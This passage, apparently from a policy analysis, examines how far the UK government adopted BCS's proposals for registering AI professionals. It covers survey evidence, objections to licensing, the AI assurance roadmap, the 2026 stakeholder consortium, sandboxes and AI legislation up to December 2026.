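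### What the public and BCS's members think

BCS commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 2,202 UK adults online on 6 and 7 August 2025, and weighted the results to represent the population. BCS reported these findings, mostly paraphrasing the questions:

- 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to sign up to a public register and an independent code of conduct, as doctors and lawyers do.
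- 82% agreed that professionals in AI roles with a high impact on people's lives should have to be chartered or professionally registered.
- 75% said they would trust an IT professional more for being on such a register and following a code, including 21% who would trust them a lot more.
- 50% thought an independent professional body such as BCS should be responsible for high ethical and technical standards in IT.

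BCS called the support for registration in the public sector "irrefutable". The poll shows that people like the idea, but the comparison with doctors and lawyers encourages agreement, and the questions as BCS reports them do not mention costs or possible staff shortages. Support for BCS's own role is also weaker than support for a register. Asked who should be responsible, respondents could choose several answers, and 46% chose the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated digital or AI regulator.

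In a 2018 survey of BCS members, 24% of more than 4,400 respondents said that ethical standards in their organisation were quite low or very low, while 32% said they were high (BCS, 2022). BCS surveyed all its UK members in August 2023. Of the 1,304 who replied, 81% thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethics through recognised professional standards, and 82% wanted organisations to have to publish policies on the ethical use of AI. Members of a professional body are likely to favour professional standards, but about as many supported the obligation on organisations.

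In its 2023 survey, BCS also asked members about ethical challenges at work over the past year. Only 19% said they had faced one, but BCS put the figure at about a third, which seems to include the 12% who were unsure. Of those who answered a question about their employer's support, 41% had received none. Among that group, 13% said they had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their jobs. Ali found that 75% of software engineers said they had faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing, but he surveyed only 280 engineers and asked a different question.

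### Other objections

Ibrahim Habli warned at BCS's roundtable that certified people are not always competent, a warning that applies to any profession. BCS addresses this by requiring CITP holders to show every five years that they are still competent, and Revell wanted any licence to need regular renewal. But five years is a long time in AI, and BCS's *CITP Assessor Training* tells assessors to judge current competence only on the "balance of probabilities". More importantly, neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 report cites evidence that registered practitioners build safer systems than unregistered ones. BCS relies on analogies with other professions, where training and regulators' powers are very different.

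Registration also cannot make individuals answer for their employers' decisions. BCS accepts this, and in 2024 said that chief executives and boards should share accountability even if they have no technical background. It asked for published ethics policies that also apply to them, and for protected ways to raise concerns. A register of technologists would achieve none of this. To address this, the manifesto extended the registration requirement to some leaders, but CITP assesses technical skills that many chief executives do not have.

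A UK register would have little effect on people who develop AI abroad. BCS raised the problem of international supply chains in 2022. Good AI Recruitment might build its product on a foreign company's language model, and no UK body could discipline that company's engineers. However, the UK could require people who buy, adapt and run such systems within the country to register. These practitioners could refuse a model without adequate test results, though they might not be able to find faults that its developer had missed or concealed.

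Licensing could also keep people out of the profession. The fees for CITP are modest, but the experience it requires would be a barrier for new graduates and self-taught programmers. This could work against another aim of the 2024 manifesto, to bring in more women, older people and disabled people. Requiring a licence only for the person who approves a high-impact system would avoid much of the problem, because others could work under that person's supervision. BCS's code already makes members responsible for people they supervise. BCS moved some way towards this narrower rule in 2025 by putting lead and senior staff first.

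Finally, BCS would benefit from its own proposal. It sets the CITP standard, collects fees from applicants and sells courses on AI, and in 2025 it recommended its own register to public employers. Other bodies need a licence to award CITP. BCS often compares IT professionals to doctors and solicitors, but it both represents its members and disciplines them, whereas the General Medical Council is separate from the doctors' trade union and the Solicitors Regulation Authority operates independently of the Law Society. BCS told Ali that it was "not a regulatory body". If registration became a licence, the government would probably need an independent regulator to run or oversee it, but the government had ruled out a new AI regulator in the white paper.

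## What the government adopted

By late 2026, the government had not adopted BCS's main recommendation, professional registration for the people who build and run AI. It had moved towards voluntary registration, but only for the people who check AI systems. It credited BCS with calling for this, and BCS leads the work. The government also made several other decisions that match BCS's requests, but did not credit BCS for them. These matches are weak evidence of influence on their own, because other organisations often asked for the same things.

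### The white paper

The white paper partly addressed two concerns that BCS had raised in September 2022. It proposed central functions to deal with overlap between regulators, and it suggested a pool of experts to help with their limited capacity. But businesses had also complained about overlapping rules, so the government might have added the central functions without BCS's input. The white paper did not include any of BCS's six extra principles as a separate principle.

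### The February 2024 response

In its reply to the consultation, the UK government named BCS once, in a list of 14 partners that helped organise roundtables and workshops. It did not link BCS to any policy.

The government made no commitment to register AI practitioners or set professional standards for them. The idea appears only in its summary of three events with academics and research organisations, where some participants called for AI engineers and developers to be certified to increase public confidence. The government did not say whether it agreed with them. One of the events was about AI safety, and Carolyn Ten Holter had made a similar point at BCS's safety roundtable, so her remark may be one of those summarised.

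The UK government's plans for skills were about training. It pointed to £290 million of spending on AI skills and talent since 2018, and promised a framework describing the skills that everyone from "AI citizens" to "AI professionals" needs. A framework like this can help an employer write a job advert, but nobody checks individuals against it or removes them for misconduct.

Most respondents supported the planned statutory duty on regulators, but the government preferred a voluntary approach, which it considered more adaptable, and said it would keep the question under review. It asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Even if introduced, the duty would not have required any practitioner to register.

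The government did more about regulators' capacity. It announced £10 million to help them develop expertise and tools. It dropped the idea of a shared pool of experts, although over three quarters of those who answered the question had favoured one. Regulators had said they needed skills specific to their own fields. Divided equally among the 14 regulators, the money would be about £700,000 each. BCS had worried that regulators would have to re-examine a product each time it changed, and a single fund for research and tools would not cover that recurring work for long.

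To reduce overlap, the government had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors, and it published guidance for regulators and planned a steering committee. These steps fit BCS's 2022 concerns, but nearly all respondents had supported the central functions, so the steps are not evidence that BCS in particular influenced the government.

Some of BCS's other requests made less progress:

- Respondents asked for new principles on operational resilience and data quality, both close to BCS's requests. The government replied that the existing principles already covered resilience. On data, it pointed to data protection law, which applies only to personal data.
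- BCS had wanted governance that could handle international supply chains. The government illustrated the problem with an invented accountancy firm whose recruitment software discriminates because of a foreign company's AI model. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, even though the model's developer was better placed to prevent the harm. The government promised more analysis but did not change the law.
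- F-TAG had wanted organisations to be open about their use of AI. The government made it compulsory for its own departments to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions, but not for private companies.

The UK government also promised a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI, and said it would consult on making this compulsory for suppliers to the public sector. It later consulted on a self-assessment tool, which six members of BCS specialist groups reviewed in January 2025. According to BCS, they called it a valuable starting point but wanted more support for small firms. The tool covers how a company manages AI but does not assess its staff's competence.

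### The assurance roadmap of 2025

Labour won the general election of July 2024. In February 2025, BCS asked ministers in the new government to support chartered status for people in high-stakes technology roles, such as those in AI. It also said it was developing an AI specialism for CITP.

Seven months later, the UK government proposed a narrower plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), for firms that independently check other organisations' AI systems. The government valued the whole UK AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it employed 12,500 people. It thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcame the barriers to adopting AI. That would be nearly nineteenfold growth, whereas a director of the trade body techUK has spoken of sixfold growth over a decade, so the forecast is very uncertain.

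The government's main worry was that customers could not tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates for assurance skills existed, but no organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) issued them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools might use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms struggled to recruit people who understood AI, law and governance. Their clients were often reluctant to share training data or other confidential information, which auditors may need to test a system properly.

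F-TAG described much the same problem in May 2023. It expected the necessary international standards to take at least 12 to 18 months. More than two years later, the government said the standards were still developing.

The government compared three ways to improve quality. Suppose an employer wants an independent check that Good AI Recruitment's software does not discriminate:

- With professional certification or registration, the individual auditor would hold a credential showing that they had the right skills.
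- With process certification, the auditor's method, such as a particular test for bias, would carry a quality mark.
- With accreditation, UKAS would assess whether the auditor's firm was competent and impartial.

The government thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from the second or third option. Assurance firms often combine several methods for each client, so a certificate for one method might reveal little about the whole job. Certification can also be slow and expensive. One established cyber security scheme typically takes six months to a year, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. A certified method is harder to update as good practice changes. Accreditation depends on technical standards, and few suitable ones existed for AI.

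The UK government concluded that developing an assurance profession had the greatest potential in the near term. A personal credential can cover judgement and conduct as well as one technique, which suits work that varies from client to client. But the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated body and a professional standard, because nobody had settled what assurance professionals needed to know. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors who examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. A single qualification might therefore suit neither group well.

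The government planned to bring together a consortium, which would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and working out what information auditors need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

The UK government cited BCS's call for "registration of AI assurance professionals" as evidence of demand for a profession. This is the clearest credit BCS has received for any of its AI recommendations. BCS itself claimed more broadly that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". The roadmap contains several of BCS's themes, including ethics, skills and registration. But the government also drew on roundtables with industry and regulators, its own economic research and the example of the UK Cyber Security Council,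 which had already created a professional standard for its field. BCS probably influenced the decision to develop a profession, though it is unclear how much.

### The consortium of 2026

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026. DSIT convened it for an initial year, and BCS leads it. The chair is Emma McGuigan, a BCS Fellow whom Penketh described in January 2026 as BCS's lead on AI. The vice chair is Sharron Gunn, BCS's chief executive.

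According to BCS, the other founding members are:

- UKAS
- the British Standards Institution
- the National Physical Laboratory
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton
- Adam Leon Smith, who co-edited F-TAG's 2023 paper.

Leon Smith is a member of the consortium as an independent expert, but his membership links it directly to F-TAG's original proposal. BCS's position also gives it strong influence over a scheme from which it could profit. The other members may balance this, particularly UKAS and the British Standards Institution, which have their own interests in accreditation and standards. techUK leads a separate industry advisory group.

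BCS has since published a more detailed plan that puts registration earlier than the government had proposed. The government wanted the code and skills framework first, and a certification or registration scheme afterwards. BCS lists both the code and a registration process among the first year's results, and calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. By contrast, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) presents the first year's work as preparation for a future certification scheme and does not mention a register.

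Unlike registration, a certificate may only show that someone once had certain skills. BCS's plan leaves the choice between the two open for another group within the consortium to consider. That group will also look at whether the profession should include people who check their own employer's AI.

Two other parts of the plan resemble BCS's 2022 request for auditable data in a standard form. One group is mapping the information that auditors need, and another is examining data standards and how well the UK's approach fits with those of the EU and the US. But BCS wanted the data for regulators, while the consortium is mainly concerned with assurance providers. The consortium does not appear to have published its code or skills framework yet. Its first year runs until June 2027.

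### Who the scheme leaves out

The consortium's scheme would cover someone who audits Good AI Recruitment's software, but not the engineers who built it or the managers who use it to choose applicants. A professional body might remove an auditor from the register for hiding evidence of bias, but an engineer who hid the same evidence would face no such penalty unless they had chosen to join a body such as BCS.

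The scheme is also voluntary. Auditors need not join, and the company need not hire one. techUK reports that investors already ask for evidence of assurance, insurers take it into account, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. If they also insisted on registered auditors, unregistered ones would lose work, which could partly make up for the scheme being voluntary, but engineers still would not have to register.

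Many people are left out. The UK government estimated in 2024 that the AI industry employed over 50,000 people, about four times its later estimate for assurance. Even the larger estimate excludes many people who buy and run AI systems in banks, hospitals and other organisations.

### Sandboxes

The government first responded to the demand for sandboxes in February 2024, when it funded a pilot in which four regulators jointly advised firms on the rules for new products. The pilot could help Good AI Recruitment understand its legal duties, but it did not offer the company the supervised software testing that F-TAG had wanted.

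DSIT later proposed an AI Growth Lab, where the government could temporarily change or suspend some rules for firms testing AI. In its January 2026 reply, BCS said the lab would make it "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt AI. Penketh reported that BCS's experts saw few rules that prevented innovation. The bigger obstacle was uncertainty, for example about how data protection law applies to training AI models.

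BCS therefore wanted the lab mainly to give clear advice from regulators. It accepted small, reversible changes, such as more time to file certain reports, but opposed suspending rules on safety, fundamental rights or consumer protection. It wanted the lab to be run by central government and overseen by a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts.

In June 2026 the government announced a £200 million package that included "AI adoption growth labs", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. It is unclear whether these labs will be able to suspend rules or will have the oversight BCS requested. The government had already proposed a sandbox in the white paper, so BCS supported this policy but did not originate it.

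### Public-sector jobs

In January 2025, BCS welcomed a government plan for digital public services. BCS's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025) praised the plan for recognising that accountability belongs in the job descriptions of people leading AI projects. This is weaker than compulsory registration, which BCS proposed for public-sector technology roles in September 2025 and for the NHS's digital, data and technology staff in November 2025. There is no sign that the government has agreed to either proposal.

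### AI legislation in late 2026

Licensing would require legislation, and ministers have been reluctant to pass a law dedicated to AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, October 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

That month the government proposed adding powers over AI companies to a cyber security bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The powers would not require individual practitioners to register.

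In early December, the government said it would seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing a dedicated UK law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek this agreement, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Days later, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest AI models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

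Reynolds's objection is much weaker against licensing. A rule about who may run AI systems in Britain would put no direct demands on foreign developers, so it would give them little reason to withhold their models. It would still need time in Parliament and a regulator to enforce it, and the government has announced neither.

The table shows what had become of BCS's main requests by early December 2026.

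| BCS's request | Outcome | Date | Link to BCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent regulators from contradicting each other | Central functions proposed, then partly set up | March 2023; February 2024 | Weak: a match without credit |
| Give regulators enough capacity | £10 million fund | February 2024 | Weak: a match without credit |
| Add six principles | Not adopted | – | None |
| Test AI in sandboxes | Advice pilot, then funding for growth labs | February 2024; June 2026 | Weak: BCS supported a government idea |
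| Register AI assurance professionals | Voluntary code in preparation; register likely | September 2025; June 2026 | Strong: the government credits BCS, which leads the work |
| Register people who build and run AI | Not adopted | – | None |
| Require registration for public-sector technology jobs | No sign of adoption | – | None |
| License AI practitioners by law | Not adopted | – | None |
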